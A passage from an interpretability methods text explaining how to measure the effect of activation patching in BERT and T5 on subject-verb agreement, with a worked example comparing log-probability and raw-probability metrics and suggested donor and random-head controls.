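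For the metric, *The Kinetics of Reasoning* defines a state's effect as the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer (2025) when a corrupt state replaces a clean one. The same measure works in the other direction. For BERT and T5, it could be

$$\Delta=\log p_{\text{patched}}(\text{are})-\log p_{\text{corrupt}}(\text{are}),\qquad R=\frac{\Delta}{\log p_{\text{clean}}(\text{are})-\log p_{\text{corrupt}}(\text{are})},$$

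where $R$ is the share of the original gap that the patch restores.

Suppose BERT gives "are" a probability of 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupt run and 0.4 after patching. T5 gives it 0.4, 0.05 and 0.2, because half of its probability goes to other ways of filling the gap in every run. The raw probability rises by 0.3 in BERT and 0.15 in T5, which makes the patch look twice as effective in BERT. The log-probability rises by 1.39 in both, and $R$ is 67% in both. The restored share computed from raw probabilities would be 43% in both, so two studies that used different formulas could report different results for identical models.

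A patch might also raise the probability of every verb. As with attribution, computing the same quantities for $\log p(\text{are})-\log p(\text{is})$ guards against this.

The source of the patch needs a control too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses donor inputs that follow the same rule but contain different words, and also patches random attention heads. For agreement, a useful donor would be "The dogs near the fence ■ in the garden". If the vector for "dogs" restores "are" as well as the vector for "keys" does, it probably encodes plural number, not just the word's identity. A donor with "dog" should then fail to restore "are".
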